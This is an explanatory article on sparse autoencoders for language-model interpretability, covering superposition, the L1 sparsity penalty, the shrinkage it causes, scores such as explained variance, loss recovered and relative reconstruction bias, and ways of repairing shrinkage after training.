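# Sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders: distorted reconstructions and misleading measures of faithfulness

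## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how is it scored?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's outputs by what happens inside it. The first SAEs for language models, in 2023, kept the number of active components low with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with how strongly the components activate. The penalty also makes the components weaker than they should be, a bias called shrinkage that several later designs aim to remove. Researchers also compare SAEs using several scores, which often give different rankings. These problems matter mainly because researchers hope to use SAEs to inspect models for safety, a purpose named in the title of the 2024 review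 *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model whose activation vector had 512 numbers, one per neuron. Anthropic notes in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that researchers can record every neuron at once and silence or stimulate any of them.

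The numbers are hard to interpret. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another, in a well-known image model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and seeing one fire reveals little about what the model has detected in its input.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out and tested on very small networks. Under this hypothesis, each feature (a property that the model represents, such as "this text is French") has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store many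 more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs, because features are then seldom active together.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from 80% of inputs), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

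*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a still smaller example of how a network can read such features back. The network stores two features, each either on or off, as a single number, the first minus the second. A value of +1 means the first is on, and −1 means the second is on. The readout fails only when both are on, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when both are off. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens for one input in ten thousand. The readout has to treat positive and negative values separately, because a purely linear readout can never explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. This is one reason an SAE's encoder contains a nonlinear step.

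Toy networks superpose features, but it is less certain whether large language models do so in the same way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that they do, because two features at right angles also produce mixed neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, as Shi and colleagues point out. Still, if the hypothesis is even roughly right, standard tools such as principal component analysis can't recover all the features, because they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions and there would be more features than that.

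### The ReLU autoencoder

The SAE is a cheap version of an older technique, sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of directions such that a few of them suffice to rebuild any given data point. The standard form from 2023, the ReLU SAE, has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

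x̂ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here c is a centring bias, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The matrix E has one row for each latent, or unit of the SAE, and b holds one bias per latent, which shifts the level at which that latent starts to fire. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so zᵢ, the activation of latent i, is either zero or positive. The column dᵢ of the matrix D is the latent's decoder direction, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. These columns together form the dictionary, which usually has many more columns than the vector it describes has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one of 16 million on GPT-4.

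Finding the sparsest exact combination of dictionary directions for a given vector is NP-hard, so a single pass through E and a ReLU can only approximate it. Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for accepting this approximation. An SAE scales to very large datasets (they used 8 billion activation vectors), and a stronger solver might find features that the model itself can't access because it contains no such solver.

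Training adjusts E, D and the two biases to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, a coefficient λ times the sum of the activations. (The L1 norm of a list is the sum of its absolute values, and z has no negative entries.) A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Values of λ don't transfer directly between papers, since some groups average the squared error over the vector's entries and others sum it.

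Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low, but they penalise the sum of the activations because gradient descent needs a slope to follow. When an activation falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the number of active latents stays the same. It changes only in a jump when an activation reaches zero, so its slope is zero wherever it exists and gives no direction for training. The sum has a constant slope for every active latent, all the way down to zero.

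A small example shows why the sum of the activations can stand in for the number of active latents. Let x be (3, 4), with the centre at zero, and let the dictionary contain three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly from the first two, with activations 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with activation 5. The L1 penalty is proportional to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it favours the solution with one latent. The sum of squares is 25 in both cases, so a penalty on it would not favour either solution.

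*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites more general evidence, from both experiments and theory, that training with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. But L1 is an imperfect substitute for counting active features, because it also penalizes how strongly they activate, which causes shrinkage.

The example works only because all three directions have the same length. If training could double the first two, to (2, 0) and (0, 2), the SAE would need activations of only 1.5 and 2 to rebuild x. These sum to 3.5, so the two-latent solution would now have the lower penalty. More generally, multiplying a decoder column by ten and dividing its latent's activation by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts that latent's contribution to the penalty to a tenth. An unconstrained SAE could push its penalty towards zero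 in this way without becoming any sparser. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore follow Bricken and colleagues in fixing the length of every decoder column at one.

### The scores

**L0**, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents active on an input. Gradient descent can't minimize it directly, but it is easy to count after training.

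**Mean squared error** is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many inputs. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a trivial baseline that always predicts the mean activation. One minus that ratio is the **explained variance**:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

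A perfect reconstruction gets 1, and a reconstruction no better than the mean gets 0.

The next two scores ask what the reconstruction does to the model. Researchers run the model up to the layer in question, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers carry on from there. This is **splicing**. They then look at the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token: the less probability it gives to the token that actually follows, the higher the loss. **Loss recovered** places the spliced model on a scale between the intact model and one whose activation at that layer they have ablated, usually by setting it to zero:

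loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the ablated one 5.0 and the spliced one 3.2, the SAE has recovered 90% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for the dictionary they studied most closely, which had 4,096 latents, and 94.5% for one with 131,072. A very damaging ablation can inflate the score, which depends heavily on the ablated baseline.

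Cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the token that came next. The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** compares the model's whole set of predictions before and after splicing. If p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, and q(t) the probability that the spliced model gives to it, then

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

with the sum running over all possible tokens. It is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical. Splicing may help the model on some tokens and hurt it on others, so that the average loss barely moves. The KL divergence still registers every one of those changes.

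The **automated interpretability score** tests whether people could make sense of the latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of SAE evaluations, computes it in two phases. First, a language model (GPT-4o mini) gets passages on which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description of what activates the latent. Then a language model acting as judge gets that description and 14 unmarked passages in shuffled order: ten random ones, two on which the latent fires most strongly, and two sampled with a preference for strong firing. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy averaged over a sample of 1,000 latents. Because most latents fire rarely, a judge that answered "no" to every passage would already be right about ten times in fourteen, so the practical baseline is about 71%, not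 zero.

### The trade-off curve

Reconstruction scores mean little without the corresponding L0. Reconstruction gets easier as more latents switch on, and Gao and colleagues note that it becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis in their charts as a reminder of this, because it reconstructs perfectly but with nearly every component active on every input.

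Researchers therefore train each design several times with different values of λ and compare the resulting curves. Each trained SAE is a point on its design's curve, with L0 on one axis and explained variance or loss recovered on the other. Karvonen and colleagues aim for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, though with an L1 penalty they can only control L0 indirectly, by tuning λ. One design beats another if its curve shows better reconstruction at every level of sparsity. If the curves cross, which is better depends on how many active latents the user can tolerate. People usually look at L0 values between about 20 and 200, because earlier work found the most interpretable latents in that range.

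The comparison also has to hold something else fixed, and either the number of latents or the training compute is a reasonable choice. Gao and colleagues compare designs with equal numbers of latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues match training compute, and since their design takes up to 50% more compute to train, they give the standard SAE 50% more latents.

For several years, this curve was the main evidence that a new design was an improvement. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

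### Three questions

It is easy to confuse three questions about a sparse autoencoder: whether its reconstruction matches the activation, whether that reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, and whether the latents are the model's own features. A score for one may not be evidence about the others. In their survey, Shi and colleagues similarly treat reading a feature's value, identifying its direction and substituting a reconstruction into the model as separate claims that need separate evidence.

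Mean squared error and explained variance measure how closely the reconstruction matches the activation. Loss recovered and KL divergence measure how well it preserves the model's behaviour. An SAE can do well on one kind of measure and poorly on the other, because squared error depends only on the size of a mistake, while the later layers may rely on a direction in which the activation hardly varies and make no use of one in which it varies a lot. Gao and colleagues measure downstream loss because an SAE with some reconstruction error may have missed the features that matter most for behaviour.

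Neither kind of score shows whether an SAE has found the model's features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with an infinite dictionary that has one latent for every possible activation vector and activates only one latent at a time. Its reconstruction would be perfect, so splicing it in would change nothing, and its L0 would be 1, the lowest possible for an SAE that represents anything. It would have the best possible trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without having found any structure in the model.

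The automated interpretability score tests whether a description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. A latent can therefore score well even if it tracks a pattern in the text that people can easily name but the model never uses.

Scoring an SAE is hard partly because nobody has a list of a language model's features to check it against. Even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and committed to none, and Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory, so they combined reading latents by hand, checking how often they fire, reconstruction error, and toy models with known features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder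 Benchmarks Reliable?*, still calls the field's scores proxies and warns that a score can be the same on every run and still measure the wrong thing.

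## Why does an L1 penalty shrink the activations it keeps?

The L1 term in an SAE's training loss falls whenever an active latent gets weaker. Reducing the latent slightly below its true strength raises the squared error, but by less than the L1 term falls, so the total loss is lowest at an activation somewhat below the true strength.

### The loss per feature

Suppose an activation vector contains a single feature of strength g, and the SAE has a latent whose decoder direction has length one and matches the feature exactly. If the latent fires with activation a, the loss is

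loss = (a − g)² + λa

The slope of this loss is 2(a − g) + λ, which equals zero at a = g − λ/2. Activations can't be negative, so when g is smaller than λ/2 the lowest loss is at zero:

a = max(g − λ/2, 0)

With g = 2 and λ = 0.4, lowering the activation from 2.0 to 1.9 adds 0.01 to the squared error and reduces the penalty by 0.04. Lowering it to 1.8 adds another 0.03 to the error and again reduces the penalty by 0.04. Going to 1.7 would add 0.05 to the error, more than the reduction in the penalty, so the total loss is lowest at 1.8.

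The penalty shrinks activations even when the right latent fires, its direction is correct, and the SAE could have rebuilt the vector perfectly. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that shrinking the activations can lower the loss even when the support is already known. A ReLU encoder can compute the shrunken value exactly by projecting the vector onto the feature's direction and adding a bias of −λ/2, so longer training only brings the SAE closer to this value. The feature's frequency doesn't affect the value, because a feature present on 1% of inputs contributes 1% of the error and 1% of the penalty that it would if it were present on every input.

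The amount of shrinkage depends on how a group writes its loss. If a group averages the squared error over the vector's d entries and uses a penalty coefficient c, the loss for one feature is (a − g)²/d + ca, and the resulting activation is g − cd/2. A coefficient of 0.002 therefore reduces every active latent by 0.512 with 512 dimensions and by 4.096 with 4,096 dimensions. Papers that put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, as statisticians often do, get a shrinkage of λ instead of λ/2.

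### Weak features vanish

If several features are at right angles to one another, an error along one direction has no effect on the others, and the SAE can minimise the loss for each feature separately. The same formula then applies to each. With λ = 0.4, every feature loses 0.2, or all it has if that is less:

| True strength | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% |
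| 0.15 | 0 | 100% |

The penalty therefore distorts the proportions between features as well as their overall size. The strongest feature was a little over three times as strong as the second, and now looks four and a half times as strong. The reconstruction error is still small. The squared error is about 0.10, which is about 2% of the vector's squared length of 4.38, even though the SAE has lost one of the three features.

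A lower λ would keep the weak feature, but it could also let through false signals. Because of interference, an encoder often picks up a small signal for an absent feature, and the cut-off at λ/2 sets that signal to zero. The same amount, λ/2, is subtracted from every activation that survives. If an SAE at the minimum of this loss removes false signals of up to 0.2, it also subtracts 0.2 from the real activations it keeps.

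A strong signal can also vanish if it is spread over enough directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a vector with two parts. One is a stable cue along a single direction, such as a recurring word. The other is a random component of typical length b, spread evenly over m further directions. Each of these directions carries only about b/√m, and the cut-off applies to each separately. For b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the paper's formula gives an expected recovery of 15% of the random component's squared length when m is 25, about 1% when it is 100, and almost none when it is 400. A cue of strength 1 keeps an activation of 0.8 in all three cases.

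This calculation assumes a perfect dictionary, and Ma and colleagues present it as a simplified model, not a description of SAE training. They prove a similar result for the TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, without shrinking them. If k is small, the TopK SAE also misses most of the spread-out component, so part of this loss comes from sparsity itself.

### Overlapping directions

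In a large dictionary, some directions must overlap. Let two decoder directions have inner product ρ, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they are identical, and suppose that both features are present and strong enough for their latents to stay active. Write s₁ and s₂ for the amounts by which the two activations fall short. The squared error is s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂, and setting both slopes of the loss to zero gives

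s₁ + ρs₂ = λ/2 and s₂ + ρs₁ = λ/2

so each latent loses λ/(2(1 + ρ)).

When the directions point partly the same way, a shortfall in one latent also leaves the reconstruction short along the other direction, so the error grows faster and the shrinking stops sooner. With λ = 0.4, each latent loses 0.2 if ρ is 0, but 0.13 if ρ is 0.5. If the directions point partly in opposite ways, the two shortfalls partly cancel, and each latent loses more, 0.4 at ρ = −0.5.

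With three or more latents the losses can be uneven. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives a general solution for regression with an L1 penalty. In the notation used here, it makes the list of shortfalls equal to

s = (λ/2)(AᵀA)⁻¹1

where the columns of A are the active decoder directions and 1 is a column of ones. Some entries of s can be negative, which means that a latent comes out too *strong*. For example, let two directions be at right angles and let a third have an inner product of 0.6 with each of them. With λ = 0.4, the first two latents lose 0.29 each and the third gains 0.14. The sum of the activations still falls, as it always does under this formula, but some strength has moved to the direction that lies between the other two.

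### One latent for two features

So far the dictionary has stayed fixed. Training also adjusts the directions, and the L1 penalty biases those as well.

The L1 penalty favors one latent over two, as in the earlier example of the vector (3, 4), and this is harmful when the vector really contains two features. Suppose two orthogonal features always fire together, each with strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent along their sum, which has length √2, incurs √2·λ, about 29% less. The merged latent also shrinks by a smaller fraction, because λ/2 is subtracted once instead of twice. More generally, the length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths, so one latent for a recurring combination never incurs a larger penalty than separate latents for its parts.

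Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that this saving can push other features out of the dictionary. In Till's example, an SAE has three latents for three features, two common ones that often occur together and a rare one. The SAE can learn one latent for each common feature alone and one for the pair, which leaves no latent for the rare feature. If all three features are orthogonal with strength 1 and λ is 0.4, the merged latent lowers the loss (error plus penalty) by 0.19 each time the pair occurs, and the missing latent raises it by 0.64 each time the rare feature occurs. The SAE therefore gets a lower loss by dropping the rare feature if the pair is more than about 3.3 times as common. A wider dictionary would have room for the rare feature, but Till points out that the SAE might use the extra latents for more combinations, such as the same pair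 in different proportions.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested the argument on synthetic data with four features, split into two sets of two. Every input contained one feature from each set, as a drawing has one colour and one shape. A toy network stored the four features in two dimensions, and the test was whether SAEs could recover them. When the two features in each input had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found even one of the original features, and the other latents mostly pointed towards pairs of features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly.

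It is debatable whether this was a failure. A commenter on the post objected that if features only ever occur in pairs, the data give no reason to treat the original four directions as the true ones. In a further experiment, where 75% of inputs contained only one feature, more of the SAEs found the original features, but no combination of λ and learning rate made them do so reliably.

Two dimensions leave very little room for separate features. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), an SAE with a small L1 penalty perfectly recovered four features that fired independently in 50 dimensions, and failed only when one feature never fired without another. Merging can also happen without an L1 penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that squared error alone makes an SAE with too few active latents mix orthogonal features.

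### The Lasso and refitting

Statisticians knew about shrinkage long before SAEs. In 1996 Robert Tibshirani introduced the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, and its name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". For a fixed dictionary, finding the best activations for one vector is a Lasso problem in which the coefficients can't be negative. The vector is the data to explain, the decoder directions are the predictors and the activations are the coefficients. Unlike the Lasso, an SAE also learns the predictors, and its encoder has to approximate the solution in a single pass.

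The standard remedy is to use the Lasso only to select predictors, then refit their coefficients by ordinary least squares. In the example with three orthogonal features, refitting raises 1.8 and 0.4 back to 2.0 and 0.6. The third feature stays at zero because the Lasso never selected it. Refitting also can't split a merged latent in two, since it changes only how strongly each latent fires.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested for shrinkage by refitting the activations while keeping the decoder and which latents were active fixed. Refitting raised the activations of an L1 SAE by nearly a quarter on average, but left the average for a TopK SAE unchanged.

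### Noise in the encoder

Regression dilution can also make activations too low, even without an L1 penalty. In regression, noise in a predictor flattens the slope of the fitted line. An SAE's encoder has the same problem because other features interfere with its estimate of any one feature.

Suppose the encoder reads a feature's strength g plus some independent noise that averages zero. If it can only multiply this reading by a constant, the constant that minimises the squared error is

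(average of g²) / (average of g² + average of noise²)

which is always below one. For a feature that fires with strength 1 on 10% of inputs, and noise with an average square of 0.01, the constant is 0.91. If the feature fires on only 1% of inputs, it is 0.5, because noise now makes up half of what the encoder reads. A ReLU encoder does better than this, since it can ignore small readings, but it can't remove noise from the readings it keeps.

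Shrinkage subtracts an amount that depends on λ, and it disappears if λ is zero. Dilution multiplies the activation by a factor that depends on the noise, remains when λ is zero and is worse for rare features. Scaling up a diluted latent afterwards doesn't help, because that amplifies the noise along with the signal. Refitting each input separately, as in the frozen-support test, bypasses the encoder and could correct both shrinkage and dilution. The TopK result helps separate the two effects. A TopK encoder is noisy too, but its activations did not rise on average, which suggests that most of the rise in the L1 SAE came from shrinkage.

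### Latents that stop firing

Many SAEs contain dead latents, which never fire. A ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so a latent whose ReLU input is negative on all the training data gets no gradient and can't recover. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that the L1 penalty causes both dead latents and shrinkage.

Their argument is that the ideal activations, the Lasso solution, can change sharply when the input changes slightly. For example, two active latents might have directions with an inner product of 0.99. If the input's inner product with one direction then rises by 0.01 relative to its inner product with the other, the gap between the two ideal activations changes by 1. A one-layer encoder needs very large weights to respond this sharply, and gradient descent tends to keep weights small. On this account,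 training instead pushes the unstable latents below zero, where they stay.

Chaudhry and colleagues call the Lasso solution a discontinuous function of the input, which is too strong. *LASSO reloaded* (2022) shows that under certain conditions the solution changes at a limited rate, although the limit grows as the active directions get closer to linear dependence. The argument by Chaudhry and colleagues still holds, because it only needs the function to be steep.

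They propose a design that adds a small penalty on the squares of the activations, to limit the steepness, and gives each latent its own L1 coefficient. At the strength they use for the squared penalty, 0.0001, their guarantee still allows the ideal activations to change about 35 times as fast as the input. They compared the design with TopK on synthetic data with heavily overlapping directions and on two language models, Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B:

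| Data | Target L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, new design | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

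These results give only weak support to the claim about L1. When the synthetic directions did not overlap, SAEs with L1-type penalties had few dead latents, which fits the idea that overlap is part of the cause. But TopK has no L1 penalty, and it has the most dead latents in four of the five rows, so something else must be causing them there. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained TopK without the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents, so the rates are weak evidence about TopK as people normally train it. Their head-to-head comparisons also leave out the plain L1 SAE, which is the design the theory is about.

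They also prove that an idealised version of their design eliminates shrinkage, but the proof assumes most of this result, because it takes for granted that the L1 penalty on every true feature becomes negligible. In practice, on Pythia 70M at an L0 of about 128, the total size of the reconstruction's entries was 0.876 of the original's, compared with 0.954 for TopK. Missing features also make a reconstruction smaller, so this ratio doesn't measure shrinkage alone, but it provides no evidence that the new design has removed the bias.

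Their formula gives the most active latents the lightest penalty and rarely active ones a penalty up to a thousand times heavier. This contradicts their explanation that more latents survive because a heavier penalty on the most active ones leaves room for the others.

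## How large is the shrinkage in trained autoencoders, and can it be repaired afterwards?

In trained L1 SAEs, shrinkage ranges from almost nothing to nearly 30%, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the penalty. Correcting the activations afterwards is easy but usually removes only a small part of the SAE's total error. Nobody knows the true strengths of a language model's features, so researchers estimate shrinkage indirectly, mostly with three measurements.

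### The norm ratio

If every active latent is too weak, the reconstruction should be shorter than the original activation vector. The norm ratio measures this as the length of the SAE's output divided by the length of its input.

In early 2024, researchers trained L1 SAEs with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activation vectors. They used a penalty coefficient of 0.002, which gives the loss of 0.512 per active latent calculated earlier. The average norm ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

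A reconstruction can also be too short because the SAE missed a feature, so the norm ratios for the first five layers don't mean that activations there were 11–16% too weak. Suppose an input contains two features at right angles, with strengths 2 and 1, and the SAE gets the first exactly right but misses the second. The input has length √5, or about 2.24, and the reconstruction has length 2, so the norm ratio is 0.89 even though no activation has shrunk.

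According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, if no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, their average squared length equals the inputs' average squared length minus the average squared error. An SAE that leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained would therefore have a norm ratio of about √0.8, or 0.89, even with no shrinkage. So the norm ratio can't measure shrinkage on its own, and neither can the size ratio that Chaudhry and colleagues report.

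### Relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that separates the two effects better. Their relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to minimise the squared error. Writing E for an average over inputs and s for 1/γ, the error after rescaling is

E‖sx̂ − x‖² = s²E‖x̂‖² − 2sE[x·x̂] + E‖x‖²

The slope with respect to s is zero at s = E[x·x̂] / E‖x̂‖², which gives

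γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x·x̂]

A γ of 0.9 means the reconstructions are at 90% of their best size. In the example with the missed feature, both averages are 4, so γ is 1. If the remaining latent shrinks from 2 to 1.8, γ falls to 3.24/3.6 = 0.9, matching the latent's own 10% shrinkage. The norm ratio falls to 0.80 because it reflects both the shrinkage and the missing feature.

γ is a single average, so it can hide errors in individual latents. When the active directions are at right angles, γ is a weighted average of each latent's activation divided by its true strength, and strong latents get most of the weight. In the earlier example where 2.0 became 1.8 and 0.6 became 0.4, γ is 0.89, close to the strong latent's 0.9, even though the weak latent has lost a third of its strength. Opposite errors can also cancel. If two features both have strength 1 and their latents fire at 1.2 and 0.6, γ is exactly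 1. The L1 penalty can cause such opposite errors when three or more latents overlap.

The most detailed measurements come from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who trained L1 SAEs with different penalties on Gemma-7B, a language model from Google. These are some of their results for the attention output in layer 20:

| Penalty coefficient | L0 | γ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 0.715 | 69% |
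| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 0.786 | 83% |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 0.841 | 90% |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 0.878 | 93% |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 0.895 | 97% |

Gated SAEs, which their paper introduced to avoid the bias, had a γ between 0.99 and 1.04 at the same site.

A lower penalty reduces shrinkage, but less than one might expect from the one-feature formula. The coefficient falls ninefold from the top row to the bottom, while the shortfall falls only from 28.5% to 10.5%. This is probably because the bottom SAE uses thirty times as many latents to represent the vector. Each latent is weaker on average, so subtracting a given amount removes a larger share of it.

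Shrinkage also varies with where in the model the SAE is trained. In Pythia-2.8B, γ was between 0.75 and 0.93 for L1 SAEs on attention outputs, excluding one that almost never fired, and between 0.92 and 1.02 for those on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

Values of γ well above 1 usually indicate a training problem. Two L1 SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B had similar L0 values, 46 and 50. The first had almost no dead latents and a γ of 0.87. In the second, only 9% of latents ever fired and γ was 2.18, so its reconstructions were more than twice their optimal size. Loss recovered was still similar for the two, at 98% and 96%, partly because ablation at this layer greatly increases the model's loss.

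Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, reported a γ of about 0.98 for SAEs on a chess-playing model and about 0.80 for SAEs on an Othello-playing one. Both figures cover plain L1 SAEs, Gated SAEs, and versions of both with a penalty that changes during training. The plain L1 SAEs had the worst bias, but neither figure is an estimate of their shrinkage alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that γ differs between the games because of the models or the data.

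Their L1 SAEs also minimised the length of the error instead of its square, which changes the predicted shrinkage. In the one-feature case, a penalty coefficient λ below 1 would cause no shrinkage if the SAE could otherwise rebuild the vector perfectly. If an error of length r remains at right angles to the feature, the latent shrinks by λr/√(1 − λ²), which is 0.31 when λ = 0.3 and r = 1. Shrinkage under this loss therefore depends on the SAE's other errors, so a γ from these SAEs isn't directly comparable with one from an SAE trained on squared error.

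More recent SAEs without an L1 penalty show little of this bias. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measured γ on two Gemma 2 models, both for SAEs they had trained on medical text and for SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. All were JumpReLU SAEs, and their γ was close to 1. The medical SAEs still explained about 15–20% more variance than those from Gemma Scope, so SAEs with γ near 1 can miss very different amounts of information.

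### Refitting the activations

The third measurement is the refitting test mentioned earlier, also called support-frozen refinement. Researchers refit the activations with the support and the decoder fixed, and the activations should rise if the L1 penalty was shrinking them.

Gao and colleagues applied this test to ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and to TopK SAEs. The activations rose on average in the ReLU SAEs but not in the TopK SAEs, which also changed less. Refitting noticeably improved the squared error and the spliced model's predictions for both designs, but it closed only part of the gap between them, so the ReLU SAEs had other problems besides weak activations.

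*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* repeated the test in July 2026 on a toy model that stores 22 of 32 possible features in eight dimensions. The two SAEs had similar sparsity, and the test used 5,000 held-out activation vectors:

| SAE | L0 | Reduction in squared error | Average change in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The rise in the activations is stronger evidence of shrinkage than the lower error, because the TopK SAE's error also fell by almost two thirds while its average activation stayed the same. Some of its activations must have been too strong and others too weak.

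A rise in one latent doesn't prove shrinkage either, because refitting can raise a latent to compensate for a feature the SAE missed. Suppose a latent has a correct activation of 2, and the SAE misses a feature of strength 1 whose direction has an inner product of 0.3 with the latent's. Refitting raises the activation to 2.3, which is too high. The TopK comparison is useful because a TopK SAE also misses features, yet its activations didn't rise on average.

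The 91.2% is probably higher than refitting could achieve in a language model. Each toy feature is absent from 95% of inputs, so an average input contains only one or two of them. Four latents with freely adjustable strengths can easily fit such an input, even if some of their directions are wrong.

The toy results also show that a lower error may not mean a better dictionary. Before refitting, the average squared error was 0.0143 for L1 SAEs at this setting and 0.0106 for TopK. Applying the percentage reductions gives errors of roughly 0.0013 and 0.0037 after refitting, so the L1 SAEs end up with the lower error. Yet the L1 dictionaries contained a close match for only 77% of the features that the toy model stored, while the TopK dictionaries contained one for every feature.

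### Why squared error barely registers the bias

An SAE can shrink every activation by 10% and still have an almost perfect reconstruction score. If x̂ = 0.9x, the error is 0.1x, and its squared length is 1% of that of x. Uniform shrinkage of 20% gives a squared error of 4%, and 30% gives 9%.

The effect is even harder to see in an SAE that also misses features. Suppose that its reconstructions, scaled to their best size, would explain a share C of the squared length. With a bias of γ, the unexplained share is

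(1 − C) + (1 − γ)²C

If C is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, this is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. Removing the shrinkage would cut the SAE's error by about 4%, to 0.200, even though every activation had been 10% too weak. A researcher who looked only at squared error could easily attribute the extra error to a slightly smaller dictionary or a shorter training run.

### Repair after training

The researchers who measured the norm ratios on Pythia-70m also tried to repair their SAEs. They inserted a scale factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, froze most of the SAE, and trained the rest without the L1 penalty on the same 100 million tokens of text. The successful versions converged after 20 to 30 million tokens.

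They measured the effect on the squared error and on perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. The perplexity gap is the difference between the spliced model and the intact one. The table gives averages over the six layers:

| Parameters trained | Reduction in squared error | Perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, penalty still on | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale factors only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
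| Scale factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors and whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

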